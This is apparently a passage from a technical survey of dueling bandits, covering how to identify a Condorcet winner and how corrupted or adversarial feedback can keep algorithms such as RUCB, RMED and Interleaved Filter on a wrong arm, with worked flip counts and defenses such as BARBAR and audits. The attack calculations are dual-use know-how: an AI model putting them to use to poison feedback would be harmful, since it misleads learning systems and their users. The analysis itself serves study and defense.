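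The expected number of duels is at most on the order of K/Δ² · (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)), where Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms. Two nearly equal losers can therefore make the bound very large, as in the knockouts that Yue and colleagues warned about. A variant avoids this if the learner knows a lower limit on the gaps between the winner and the other arms.

In *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) removed the dependence on the losers' gaps without such knowledge. Their algorithm, MidSearch, looks for an opponent against which the typical remaining arm does badly. It tests all the remaining arms against that opponent, discards the worse half, and repeats. It needs log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δi² duels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

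Maiti and colleagues describe this as optimal. Saad and colleagues point out that the matching lower bound holds only when the Condorcet winner is every other arm's strongest opponent. That isn't true in the four-arm example, where fewer duels are enough to prove the winner.

### Ruling out the losers

If a Condorcet winner exists, the learner can also identify it by showing that every other arm loses to at least one arm. *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (Karnin, 2016) builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm first explores with a moderate chance of error to find a likely winner and, for each other arm, the opponent that beats it most clearly. It then checks those few pairs with fresh duels at the strict error level δ, and starts again if the check fails.

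For the four arms, the checks cost the following, in multiples of log(1/δ):

| Arm to rule out | Through W | Through its strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 100 (Z) |
| Y | 100 | 5 (X) |
| Z | 100 | 100 (W or Y) |
| **Total** | **600** | **205** |

Wang and Ding's test, at a 1% error per pair, takes about 6,300 duels for the first set of checks and about 1,930 for the second, if the observed rates match the true ones.

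These totals leave out the duels needed to find the right opponents. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020) gives Karnin's total number of duels as O(K²/Δ² + K/Δ² · log(1/δ)). The first term is for the search and doesn't depend on δ. If both terms have the same constant, the first is larger until log(1/δ) exceeds K, which for 64 arms requires an error probability δ below about 10⁻²⁸.

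The search matters less with four arms. Saad and colleagues restate Karnin's bound in terms of the individual gaps, and its search term is about 1,120 on this matrix. With all constants set to one, the indirect proof then takes fewer duels than the direct one when δ is below about 6%.

### The cost of finding a strong opponent

Saad and colleagues reduce the search by letting the learner settle for a good opponent instead of the best one. Suppose that, for loser i, any of its si strongest opponents will do, and that the weakest of these beats i by a margin gi. There are then two costs:

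- The *certification cost* is Σ log(1/δ) / gi², for checking that each loser really loses to its chosen opponent.
- The *exploration cost* is Σ K / (si gi²), plus log(1/δ) times the largest single term in that sum, for finding the opponents.

The exploration cost contains K/si because a learner that tries opponents at random needs about that many attempts to find one of the si.

Suppose one of 64 arms loses to one opponent 90% of the time and to seven others 70% of the time. Insisting on the strongest opponent takes about 400 duels to explore and 6·log(1/δ) to certify the loss, where δ is the allowed probability of error. Accepting any of the eight takes 200 and 25·log(1/δ). Leaving aside the "largest term", accepting any of the eight is better at a 1% error probability, taking about 315 duels compared with 430. At an error probability of one in a trillion, insisting on the strongest is better,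 taking about 570 duels compared with 890.

Their algorithm, FC-CWI, balances these costs without knowing the gaps:

1. It guesses a total budget and divides it among about log K rounds, with equal shares for the arms still in contention.
2. It spends a quarter of each arm's share looking for a strong opponent among all K arms, including those it has already discarded. It spends another quarter on fresh duels with the opponent it finds.
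3. It spends the other half estimating how the arm does against the tougher part of the remaining field, between the worst eighth and the worst quarter of its win rates.
4. It adds the two results into a score, counting the strong-opponent result only if it is a loss, and discards the lowest-scoring eighth of the arms.
5. When one arm is left, the algorithm accepts it if every discarded arm had a clearly negative score, or if direct duels show that the survivor beats everyone. Otherwise it doubles the budget and starts again.

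Step 3 protects a Condorcet winner that is nearly tied with one rival. Its duels with that rival would give it a score close to zero, but it can still stand out by beating most of the others by a clear margin.

Apart from logarithmic factors, FC-CWI needs no more duels than the direct proof or the best combination of exploration and certification, whichever takes fewer. When δ is fixed and there are many arms, this bound can be as small as 1/K of Karnin's.

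The lower bound also has two parts. The first is that any correct algorithm needs, on average, at least a quarter of log(1/(4δ)) times the sum of 1/gi² duels, where gi is now the margin by which loser i's strongest opponent beats it. The second part covers exploration. For any matrix without ties, Saad and colleagues construct another with the same winner and the same losing margins in each row, but in different places. On that matrix, the algorithm has at least a δ chance of needing as many duels as the exploration term, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that already knew which duels to run might do better on the original matrix. The proofs assume that all win probabilities lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which excludes X's 0.95 against Y.

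### Average budgets and guaranteed budgets

Karnin's bound is on the average number of duels, while the bound for FC-CWI is on the actual number and holds with probability 1 − δ. The two can differ by a factor of up to K.

Suppose the exploration stage picks a poor set of opponents once in 100 runs. Repeating the stage in those runs adds little to the average number of duels. But if the allowed failure probability δ is one in a billion, a budget of duels that falls short once in 100 runs is not enough. The exploration budget must cover a long series of unlucky searches, so it includes a term with log(1/δ).

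In the four-arm example, this term is 400·log(1/δ), for finding Z as X's opponent. Certification adds 205·log(1/δ), for a total of 605·log(1/δ), slightly more than the direct proof needs. The indirect proof therefore saves duels on average when δ is small, but the formula shows no saving in the guaranteed budget.

### Tests on artificial matrices

Saad and colleagues compared FC-CWI with MidSearch and Karnin's algorithm, which they call Explore–Verify. They first tuned one constant for each on a matrix of 128 arms, where the winner's smallest gap was 0.05 and a fifth of the losers' pairings had a gap of 0.30. The rest were ties. With δ at 10%, all three algorithms found the winner in all ten trials:

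| Algorithm | Median duels |
|---|---|
| FC-CWI | 1.95 million |
| Explore–Verify | 4.00 million |
| MidSearch | 8.42 million |

Without constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give only about 17,000 duels for exploration and certification on this matrix, so they are better for comparing how the number of duels grows than for planning an experiment. The guarantee for FC-CWI also requires the algorithm's constant to be above a value that the researchers don't specify, and they ran it with the constant set to 0.5.

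In further tests with 64 arms, FC-CWI used fewer duels than MidSearch however lopsided the losers' duels were. Explore–Verify became competitive as those duels grew more lopsided, because strong opponents were then easier to find and check. As the number of arms increased from 100 to 900, the number of duels Explore–Verify needed rose much faster than the number FC-CWI needed, as expected from the K² term.

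FC-CWI also did well on a Bradley-Terry matrix with 200 arms, where the indirect proof offers little because the Condorcet winner is every loser's strongest opponent. It averaged about 840,000 duels, against 5.3 million for MidSearch. This advantage probably comes from smaller constants and logarithmic factors.

### What can go wrong with the indirect proof

Ruling out X, Y and Z identifies W as the winner only if a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose Z beat W 60% of the time and the other five probabilities stayed the same. There would be no winner, but X would still lose to Z, Y to X, and Z to Y. A learner that checked only those three pairs would rule out X, Y and Z and name W, even though W had not fought a duel. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, warn that algorithms that assume a winner exists can name a false one without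 anyone noticing. The direct proof would reveal the problem, because W would lose to Z.

The indirect proof may also be more vulnerable to false feedback. Some regret guarantees count only corruption in the Condorcet winner's own duels, but the fastest way to rule out X and Y uses duels without W. If someone reversed one in six of Z's wins over X, that pair would look even. The learner would then have to rule out X by dueling it against W, which takes 400·log(1/δ) duels instead of 100·log(1/δ). This is an inference from the duel counts above, since the identification results here all assume honest feedback.

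## Which false feedback changes the apparent winner, and which only slows the search?

In the four-arm example, the learner can still find W if false feedback shrinks W's leads but leaves W ahead of every rival, though this takes more duels. If the feedback puts W behind even one rival, further duels only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

### Random flips shrink every gap

Suppose every result has the same chance ε of reaching the learner reversed, whichever arm won. Arm i then appears to win if it won and the result stood, or if it lost and the result flipped:

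p′(i,j) = (1 − ε) · p(i,j) + ε · (1 − p(i,j)).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

p′(i,j) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) · (p(i,j) − 1/2).

If each result is flipped with probability ε below 1/2, every margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε but keeps its sign, so W stays the Condorcet winner. At ε = 1/2 the results are coin tosses, and above 1/2 every pair reverses, so W appears to lose to every other arm.

The number of duels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². For W against X, with a 1% chance of error and a number of duels fixed in advance:

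| Results flipped | W's apparent win rate | Duels needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 921 | – |
| 20% | 0.53 | 2,558 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.51 | 23,026 | 25 times |

The regret from these duels rises by the same factor, because each one still costs as much as before.

Careless raters have the same effect. A rater who answers 40% of the questions by tossing a coin reverses 20% of the results. The flip rate can differ from pair to pair, and W remains the winner as long as each rate is below 1/2 and doesn't depend on which arm won.

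### One changed duel in ten

Now suppose that someone changes only W's victories. If W beats a rival with probability 1/2 + Δ and a share q of its victories become defeats, its apparent win rate is (1/2 + Δ)(1 − q). Setting this equal to 1/2 − Δ gives

q = 4Δ / (1 + 2Δ).

To make a favorite that wins with probability 1/2 + Δ look like an equally clear underdog, an adversary flips a fraction q of its wins, which is (1/2 + Δ) · q = 2Δ of all duels between the two arms. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) use this calculation in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*.

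False feedback can most easily reverse W's lead over X, where the gap is smallest. Δ is 0.05 for this pair, so W wins about 550 of 1,000 duels. Changing 100 of those wins to losses, or one duel in ten, puts X ahead by 550 to 450. Changing 50 would make the pair look even. Reversing W's lead over Y or Z in the same way requires changing one duel in five.

Whether flips are random or directed, W loses its lead over another arm when the results changed against it, minus those changed in its favor, exceed a fraction Δ of the duels between the two. If 40% of results are flipped at random, W loses about 220 of its 550 wins over X but gains about 180 from its 450 defeats. The net loss is about 40 wins in 1,000 duels, and W would fall behind only if it lost more than 50.

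The learner can't detect the directed change from the results, because they have the same distribution as uncorrupted results from a world in which X beats W 55% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can avoid all harm. Suppose there are only two arms, W and X, and an attacker alters the first C/(2Δ) rounds, changing about C results. Whichever arms the learner plays in a round, its regret if W is better and its regret if X is better add up to Δ. Over the altered rounds, the two regrets total C/2, so the learner's regret is at least C/4 in one of the two worlds.

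With all four arms, false feedback that makes W lose to X doesn't make X the apparent winner, because X still loses to Z. Every arm now loses to some other arm, so the altered matrix has no Condorcet winner.

False feedback on duels that don't involve the Condorcet winner, W, can't change W's status as the winner, but it can slow the search by hiding losses that would rule out other arms. A learner that assumes a total order is less safe, because it may draw false conclusions about W from duels between other arms.

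### What experiments with random flips test

Saha and Gaillard tested RUCB, RMED, double Thompson sampling, REX3 (an older algorithm), and their own Versatile-DB on ten arms, flipping 20% and then 40% of the results at random. Regret, averaged over 20 runs, rose markedly for every algorithm as more results were flipped, and Versatile-DB had the lowest regret throughout.

The two Bradley-Terry matrices are called "Hard" and "Medium". In "Hard", the scores fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.1, and the best arm beats the second 52.6% of the time. Telling these two arms apart with a 1% chance of error takes about 3,300 duels if all the results are honest, 9,200 if 20% are flipped, and 83,000 if 40% are flipped. In "Medium", three arms share the top score, so there is strictly no Condorcet winner, and a learner that settles on any of the three adds no further regret.

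Since random flips only shrink the gaps, these runs are equivalent to uncorrupted runs on a matrix with closer contests. They show how well each algorithm copes with slower learning. The experiments included no feedback that favored the wrong arm, so they don't show whether any of the algorithms would resist it. The share of false results is a poor measure of the danger, since flipping 40% at random leaves W ahead of X, while flipping 10% against W puts W behind.

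### Before or after the learner's choice

To say how much harm an attacker can do, researchers have to specify when it acts, what it knows and how they count its changes to the feedback.

In an *attack before the choice*, the attacker changes results without knowing which pair the learner will pick that round. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) set out this model for bandits with numerical rewards, and Agarwal and colleagues adapted it to duels. In each round, every pair of arms gets a random result, the attacker sees all the results and can reverse any of them, and the learner then picks a pair and sees its result. Lyu and colleagues describe such an attacker as making all its changes before the learner's first action, but in the version by Agarwal and colleagues, the attacker acts in every round and can respond to all the learner's past choices.

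In an *attack after the choice*, the attacker sees the chosen pair and its true result, then decides whether to flip the result. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) argues that this is closer to real manipulation, where the attacker usually knows what the learner is comparing.

An attacker who acts after the learner chooses a pair may need to change far fewer results than one who acts before. Suppose a learner duels W against X 2,000 times, at unpredictable moments, in a run of a million rounds. An attacker who acts after the choice can make W seem likely to lose to X by changing 200 results. One who acts before the choice has to change a tenth of the W–X results in every part of the run, or about 100,000, most of which the learner never sees.

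This difference depends on the learner choosing at random. If it follows a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule can predict the next pair and save its changes for the rounds that matter. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that randomness does not protect against an attacker who waits to see the pair. For numerical rewards and a known budget C, they show that the unavoidable extra regret is proportional to C when the attack comes before the choice and to KC when it comes after.

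Papers use different names for these models. Di and colleagues call an attacker who acts before the choice "weak" and one who acts after it "strong". Wang and colleagues call the same two "medium" and "strong", and reserve "weak" for an attacker who can't respond to the learner at all.

### What the attacker knows

In some models, the attacker sees the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback. The attacker in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which concerns numerical rewards, also knows the true value of every arm and sees the random noise before acting. The "strong" attacker in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) sees the choice and the uncorrupted observation first.

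An attacker can mislead the learner without knowing the preference matrix. Lyu and colleagues describe one that replaces the result with the toss of a biased coin whenever the learner draws the arm the attacker wants to promote. This works, but it reverses more results than necessary. Suppose W truly beats X 55% of the time, and the attacker wants X to appear to beat W 55% of the time. Independent coin tosses would reverse about half of their duels, while an attacker who knew W's true win rate would need to reverse only a tenth.

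Di and colleagues simulated four attackers, each able to flip 45 results while a learner chose among 32 options with hidden scores over 2,000 rounds. One attacker flipped results at random, and another flipped the first 45. A third knew the true preferences and flipped only results that agreed with them, which led to significantly higher regret. The fourth picked a poor option and made it win every comparison until the flips ran out. This last attack was especially effective against CoLSTIM, one of the four algorithms tested.

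The four-arm example shows why selective flips do more damage. Here is what 45 changes would do, on average, to W's record against X:

| Results changed | Duels affected | W's apparent win rate in them | Net wins taken from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| every result | 45 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| every victory of W | 82 | 0 | 45 |
| two in eleven of W's victories | 450 | 0.45 | 45 |

Changing every result wastes most of the budget, because it also turns 20 of W's defeats into victories. The other two methods take the same number of wins from W, but the last one spreads them over far more duels, so the false record looks like an ordinary close contest.

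### How to count the changes

The corruption level, C, is the number of results changed over the whole run, but papers disagree about which changes to include. Suppose that in one round an attacker reverses the results for W–X, W–Y and Y–Z. The round's contribution to C depends on the rule and sometimes on the pair the learner draws:

| Changes counted | Learner draws W–X | Learner draws Y–Z | Learner draws X–Z |
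|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| only the winner's pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the largest change to any option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the result the learner sees | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agarwal and colleagues define C over all pairs, but their regret guarantee depends only on changes to the winner's pairs. Saha and Gaillard's definition counts only the winner's pairs, including results the learner never sees. Under either guarantee, an attacker could reverse every duel between losing arms without increasing the bound. The 2018 model for numerical rewards counts the largest change to any arm in each round. Di and colleagues count only results that the learner sees, as do Lyu and colleagues and Oh (2026) in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*.

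With 64 arms, an attacker who reversed every pair in a round would add 2,016 to C by the first rule, 63 by the second and at most 1 by the last. Two guarantees that both grow in proportion to C may therefore be very different if they measure C by different rules.

The rule for counting corruption is closely tied to when the attacker acts. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) explains the connection for numerical rewards. An attacker who acts after the learner chooses could list beforehand what it would do for each possible choice, then carry out only the entry for the actual choice. This attacker's budget counts only that entry, while the budget of an attacker who must commit before the learner chooses counts the largest entry on the list.

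C can be large even when the corruption leaves the best arm in the lead, as it does when 20% of the results in every pair flip at random. In Saha and Gaillard's experiments, the best arm's nine pairs would then add about 1.8 to C each round. Their bound adds 2C to the regret, so it would allow about 3.6 of extra regret per round. Regret can't exceed 0.5 per round, so the bound is uninformative here.

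### Directed error without an attacker

Honest raters can also push results in one direction if they share a bias. Suppose the arms are two ways of writing answers, and one rater in eleven always prefers X's answers because they are longer. The others prefer W's 55% of the time. W then wins 10/11 × 0.55 = 50% of comparisons, and any larger share of biased raters would put X ahead. If the biased raters chose at random instead, W would still win 54.5%.

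The design of the comparisons can turn some directed errors into random ones. If some people always choose whichever answer comes first, and X's answer always comes first, the error favors X. Showing the two answers in random order makes those people's choices equivalent to coin tosses. Random order doesn't correct for a preference for longer answers, because X's answers are longer wherever they appear. Whether that preference is an error depends on whose judgment the preference matrix is meant to represent.

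A directed error may also be temporary. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models raters whose errors fade with experience, and its C adds up the sizes of the errors instead of counting flips. Suppose W and X duel in every round, and the error lowers W's chance of winning round t by 1/√t, or to zero if its chance is already smaller than that. X would be the apparent favorite for the first 400 rounds. W would then start winning more than half of the new duels, but its total wins would not catch up with X's until about round 1,500.

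## Why can a few false results keep a standard learner on the wrong arm?

A learner with low regret duels W against X only until the result is clear, then plays the apparent winner in nearly every round. In a run of a million rounds, it may need only a few thousand duels between the two. Those duels determine which arm it plays in the other rounds, so an attacker who falsifies a tenth of them can keep it on the wrong arm for nearly the whole run.

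Agarwal and colleagues prove that a few false results can keep Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean, RUCB and RMED on the wrong arm. These are proofs for a case with only two arms, not measurements on deployed systems.

### Why efficiency makes the attack cheap

Suppose W beats X with probability 1/2 + Δ. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker reverses enough of W's victories to make X look as strong as W really is, which changes a share 2Δ of their duels.
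2. An efficient learner needs on the order of log T / Δ² duels to tell two such arms apart. This holds for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner, so it also holds for the false one, in which X is the winner.
3. The attacker therefore changes on the order of 2Δ · log T / Δ² results, which is proportional to log T / Δ.
4. In nearly all the remaining rounds, the learner plays X against itself. Each of these rounds adds Δ to the regret, so the total grows in proportion to T.

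The learner makes no error of calculation. It behaves exactly as it should in an honest run where X is the better arm.

An attacker therefore needs fewer flipped results to mislead a more efficient learner. In an honest run, each duel between W and X adds Δ/2 to the regret, while the attack flips an average of 2Δ results per duel. If these duels are the only source of regret, the attacker needs about four flips for every unit of regret the learner would have had in an honest run.

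The counts below are for W and X alone, with Δ = 0.05 and a horizon of a million rounds. They ignore sampling noise, so W appears to win exactly 45% of its duels with X.

### Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean discard W for good

With two arms, Interleaved Filter duels W against X in every round until it eliminates one of them. Its margin falls to 0.05 after about 6,080 duels, and by then the attacker has flipped the results of about 608. The algorithm then eliminates W and plays X against itself for the remaining 994,000 rounds. The regret is about 49,800, compared with about 150 without the attack.

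The attacker can stop as soon as the algorithm removes W, because no later result can bring it back. With a horizon of a trillion rounds, the algorithm would require more evidence before removing an arm, but the attacker would need only about 1,160 flips. That is less than twice as many flips as before, and they would cause about a million times as much regret.

Interleaved Filter's one-in-a-million chance of removing the best arm assumes honest results. Under the attack, the same rule makes W's removal almost certain.

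Beat the Mean takes longer because it draws each arm's opponent at random from the current list, which includes that arm. With two arms, half its duels match an arm with itself and provide no information. The attack gives W a score of 0.475 and X a score of 0.525. Even with the narrower margins allowed under strong transitivity, the algorithm needs about 48,600 rounds to separate these scores. About 24,300 of those rounds are duels between W and X, and the attacker flips the results of about 2,430.

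Once W is gone, Beat the Mean also plays X against itself until the horizon and never has a reason to reopen the question.

### RUCB and RMED stop testing W

RUCB never removes an arm for good, but it only duels W against X while W could still plausibly be the winner.

At first, both arms are candidates, so RUCB duels them in every round. With α = 0.6, W's upper bound falls below 1/2 at about round 1,800, after about 180 flips. X is now the only candidate and becomes champion. W's upper bound against X is just under 1/2, while X's bound against itself is exactly 1/2, so RUCB pairs X with itself.

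False results have led RUCB to rank the wrong arm, X, as the best with high confidence. W would win most uncorrupted duels against X, but RUCB now rarely compares the two, so it collects little data that could correct the error.

They don't stop completely, because RUCB's slowly widening margin brings W back for another test from time to time. Soon after round 1,800 this happens about every eight rounds, but by round one million it happens only about every 4,200 rounds. The attacker continues to reverse two in eleven of W's victories, which is enough to keep W behind:

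| Round | W–X duels so far | Flips so far | Regret so far | Regret in an honest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 180 | 45 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 2,210 | 221 | 445 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 2,763 | 276 | 4,930 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,316 | 332 | 49,900 | 83 |

By the end, the attacker has changed the results of about 10% of the duels between W and X, but only 0.03% of all rounds. Over the next million rounds, the attacker would need 17 more flips, and the regret would grow by another 50,000.

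The proof doesn't strictly cover this example, because it relies on RUCB's high-probability guarantee, which takes effect only after far more than a million rounds when α is 0.6. When α is 2, the guarantee takes effect almost immediately, and the same calculation gives about 11,050 duels and 1,105 flips (0.11% of all rounds).

RMED reaches the same result. Komiyama and colleagues interpret an arm's score, I, as a likelihood of e^(−I) that the arm is the Condorcet winner. By round one million, W gets another duel only if its likelihood is above roughly one in a million. Pushing it that low takes about 2,760 duels, with 276 of the results flipped. W needs about the same number of duels to rule out X in an honest run.

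| Algorithm | W–X duels in a million rounds | Flips | Can the attacker stop once W is out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | 6,080 | 608 | yes |
| Beat the Mean, γ = 1 | 24,300 | 2,430 | yes |
| RUCB, α = 0.6 | 3,320 | 332 | no |
| RMED1 | 2,760 | 276 | no |

### What happens if the attacker stops

If the attack on RUCB ends at round 1,800, W soon gets another duel, with an uncorrupted result. W wins 55% of these duels, and each win helps keep it among the candidates. Ignoring noise, W overtakes X and becomes the only candidate by about round 7,700, when the total regret is about 190. Ending the attack on Interleaved Filter after it has removed W would not change the outcome.

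Recovery takes longer if the attack ends later. When W has just returned to the candidate set, a single loss removes it again, and its bound takes about 8% of the number of rounds played so far to climb back. That is about 150 rounds at round 1,800 and about 82,000 at round one million. W loses 45% of its honest duels, so it may have to repeat this wait several times before a run of wins keeps it in the set.

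RUCB's ability to retest an arm therefore protects it only if the attacker stops early. An attacker who continues needs to flip very few later results because RUCB collects so few.

### Close contests need more flips

When the gap is smaller, the attacker flips a smaller share of the duels but has to do so for longer. Halving Δ halves the share and quadruples the number of duels, which doubles the total number of flips. For RUCB with α = 0.6:

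| W's true win rate | W–X duels | Share flipped | Flips | Regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 82,900 | 2% | 1,660 | 9,600 |
| 0.55 | 3,320 | 10% | 332 | 49,900 |
| 0.60 | 830 | 20% | 166 | 100,000 |
| 0.70 | 207 | 40% | 83 | 200,000 |

Each flipped result also does less damage when the contest is close, because playing a nearly equal arm does little harm. Each flip adds about 6 to the regret in the first row and about 2,400 in the last. If W won only 50.1% of its duels, RUCB would need more than eight million duels to drop it, so a million rounds would not be enough.

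The rising cost comes from the kind of attack that Agarwal and colleagues chose, which leaves the contest as close as before with the arms reversed. An attacker willing to make W look much worse needs far fewer flips. Here is what it takes when W's true win rate is 0.55:

| W's apparent win rate | W–X duels | Share flipped | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 13,260 | 7.5% | 995 |
| 0.45 | 3,320 | 10% | 332 |
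| 0.40 | 830 | 15% | 124 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 30% | 40 |
| 0 | 33 | 55% | 18 |

In the last row, the attacker flips the result every time W beats X. RUCB drops W after four duels and tests it only about 30 more times in the whole run, so the attacker needs just 18 flips to add about 50,000 to the regret.

If the attacker always makes W appear to win 40% of the time, a smaller gap reduces the number of flips needed, from about 124 when W's true win rate is 0.55 to 91 when it is 0.51. The proofs by Agarwal and colleagues therefore show that a number of flips proportional to log T / Δ is enough, not that the attacker needs that many. The milder attack also leaves a less suspicious record, because a long series of straight defeats would surprise anyone who expected W and X to be close.

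The same contrast appears in ordinary bandit problems with numerical rewards. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an attacker who sets the reward to zero whenever the learner plays any arm other than the target. The number of changes depends on the target's average reward, not on how far that average is below the best arm's. If the attacker instead lowers the other arms' rewards by about twice the estimated difference between the arms, the number of changes rises as that difference shrinks.

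Numerical rewards can make an attack even easier when the attacker may change them by any amount. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) reports two-arm simulations in which an attacker made a standard confidence-bound learner play the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, the learner played that arm 156 times. The first false rewards lowered the better arm's average so far that the learner stopped choosing it. A false duel result can take away only one win, so RUCB would still test W about 39 times over the same period.

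An attack also needs a minimum amount of corruption to succeed. The confidence-bound learner that Rangi and colleagues study plays every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives, once t is large enough. They prove that an attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than log T can't make this learner's regret grow in proportion to T. RUCB's 33 duels with W in the last row of the table come from the same kind of continued exploration. "A few" false results therefore means a number that grows slowly with the horizon, not a fixed number that works for every run.

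### What the attacker has to know

The attacker has to know that W is better than X, but only needs a rough idea of the gap. W falls behind once the attacker reverses more than one in eleven of its victories. If the attacker reverses only slightly more than that, RUCB needs many more duels to drop W. In this example, the only drawback of reversing too many is that the record looks less natural.

In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the attacker must also act before the learner chooses a pair. Their proofs get around this by having the attacker predict the choice:

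- Interleaved Filter duels W and X in every round until it removes one, so the attacker only has to start at round one.
- RUCB's next pair follows from past results when there are only two arms. If both are candidates, they duel each other whichever becomes champion, and if only one is, it duels itself.
- RMED takes the arms in contention in a fixed order, and past results determine each opponent. The attacker can therefore predict its choices with any number of arms.
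- Beat the Mean picks opponents at random. An attacker who acts before the choice has to change results in rounds where an arm turns out to duel itself, which doubles the count from about 2,430 to about 4,860.

The attacker needs to know the algorithm, its settings and every past result to predict RUCB's or RMED's choices. Agarwal and colleagues say RUCB picks the candidate with the highest upper bound as champion, but in Zoghi and colleagues' version it picks a candidate at random. This difference doesn't matter with two arms, but with more, the random choice can prevent an attacker who acts before the learner from predicting the next pair.

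An attacker who acts after the choice needs none of this. It waits for a duel between W and X, and if W wins, it decides at random whether to reverse the result. The argument then extends to any learner whose regret grows with log T on every two-arm matrix. That would include a version of double Thompson sampling with such a guarantee, although its choices are random and Agarwal and colleagues don't discuss it. Rangi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for numerical rewards, where an attacker who sees each choice can defeat any learner with logarithmic regret by making an expected number of changes proportional to log T.

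With all four arms, an attacker promoting X would also have to deal with X's losses to Z. Lyu and colleagues study attacks on RUCB with many arms.

### If the learner keeps testing every arm

Suppose the learner reserves 1% of its rounds, chosen at random, for duels between W and X, and never lets that share fall. Over a million rounds, it runs 10,000 of these duels. An attacker who acts after the learner chooses each round's pair now needs about 1,000 flips to make W look like the loser by the same margin, and another 1,000 in every further million rounds. If the attacker has to act before the pair is chosen, it can't tell which rounds are reserved, so it needs about 100,000 flips per million rounds.

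Even if nobody attacks, the reserved duels add 250 to the regret in every million rounds, so regret grows in proportion to T instead of log T. The learner can't avoid this tradeoff against an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. Running fewer tests lowers regret when there is no attack, but it also means the attacker can mislead the learner by falsifying fewer results.

When an attacker must act before the learner picks an arm, the learner can test apparently poor arms less and less often, and the attacker still needs a lot of corruption to mislead it. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm, BARBAR, that does this for numerical rewards. BARBAR divides the run into increasingly long periods, tests every arm at random moments in each one, and bases its next estimates only on the latest period, so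 false rewards from an early period can't rule out a good arm permanently.

The attacker doesn't know when BARBAR will test the best arm, so it can't save its changes for those few rounds. Apart from sampling noise, it can shift an arm's estimated average in a period by at most about twice the corruption in that period divided by the number of rounds. To shift the average by 0.05 in a period of a million rounds, it needs a corruption level of at least 25,000 in that period alone.

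BARBAR loses this protection if the attacker can see the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback. Research on attacks often assumes the attacker can do this, but *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) observes that robust bandit algorithms typically assume a weaker attacker who can't.

Another defense is to check some of the results. Rangi and colleagues show that a learner with numerical rewards can restore its usual logarithmic regret, however much the attacker changes, if it can get true rewards through a secure channel or an audit. The expected number of checks is proportional to log T. In the two-arm example, RUCB would have only true results if it checked every duel between W and X, which would take about 3,300 checks in a million rounds. The other rounds match an arm with itself and need no checking.

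## Can an attacker choose the arm the learner settles on?

To make a learner settle on a particular arm, called the *target arm*, an attacker has to make that arm appear to beat every other arm. If the Condorcet winner appears to lose to even one rival, it no longer looks like the Condorcet winner, but the rival doesn't necessarily replace it.

### Removing W is not the same as installing X

Suppose an attacker in the four-arm example makes W appear to win only 45% of its duels with X and leaves the other five pairs alone. No arm then appears to beat all the others.

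RUCB's candidate set becomes empty within a few thousand rounds. The algorithm then picks a champion at random in each round and pairs it with the arm that has the highest upper bound against it. As champion, W usually faces X, X faces Z, Y faces X, and Z faces W and Y about equally often. The regret is about 0.0625 a round, slightly more than if the learner had settled on X.

This attack needs many flips because the learner never settles on one arm. A quarter of all rounds are duels between W and X, and the attacker has to keep flipping the results of a tenth of them, or about 25,000 in a million rounds.

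With Interleaved Filter, the result of the same attack depends on which arm is the first candidate and whether the learner uses pruning. If W is the first candidate, it eliminates Y and Z before it loses to X, so X is the only arm left. If X is the first candidate, Z defeats it before X can eliminate W. Without pruning, W then defeats Z, and the attack fails. In the version with pruning, X's defeat also discards W, because X was ahead of W, and the learner settles on Z.

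To make RUCB settle on X reliably, the attacker also has to make X appear to beat Z. Suppose the flipped results make X appear to beat W 55% of the time and Z 60% of the time. With α = 0.6, RUCB duels X against W about 3,320 times in a million rounds and against Z about 830 times. The attacker flips about 500 of these results. Keeping W out without making RUCB settle on another arm would take about 50 times as many flips. Once X appears to beat every other arm, RUCB mostly duels X against itself, and those rounds need no flips.

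The target can be a weak arm. The counts below assume an attacker who knows the preference matrix and reverses only enough of the target's losses to raise the target's win rate to 0.60 or 0.95 against each arm that truly beats it. The attacker leaves the target's other duels alone, and the counts ignore sampling noise.

| Target | Arms that truly beat it | Flips at 0.60 | Flips at 0.95 | Regret after a million rounds |
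|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | W, Z | 290 | 43 | about 50,000 |
| Z | W, Y | 332 | 45 | about 100,000 |
| Y | W, X | 622 | 59 | about 100,000 |

Y loses 95% of its duels with X, but an attacker needs only about twice as many flips to make the learner settle on Y as on X, and settling on Y does twice the damage.

### The attack on RUCB

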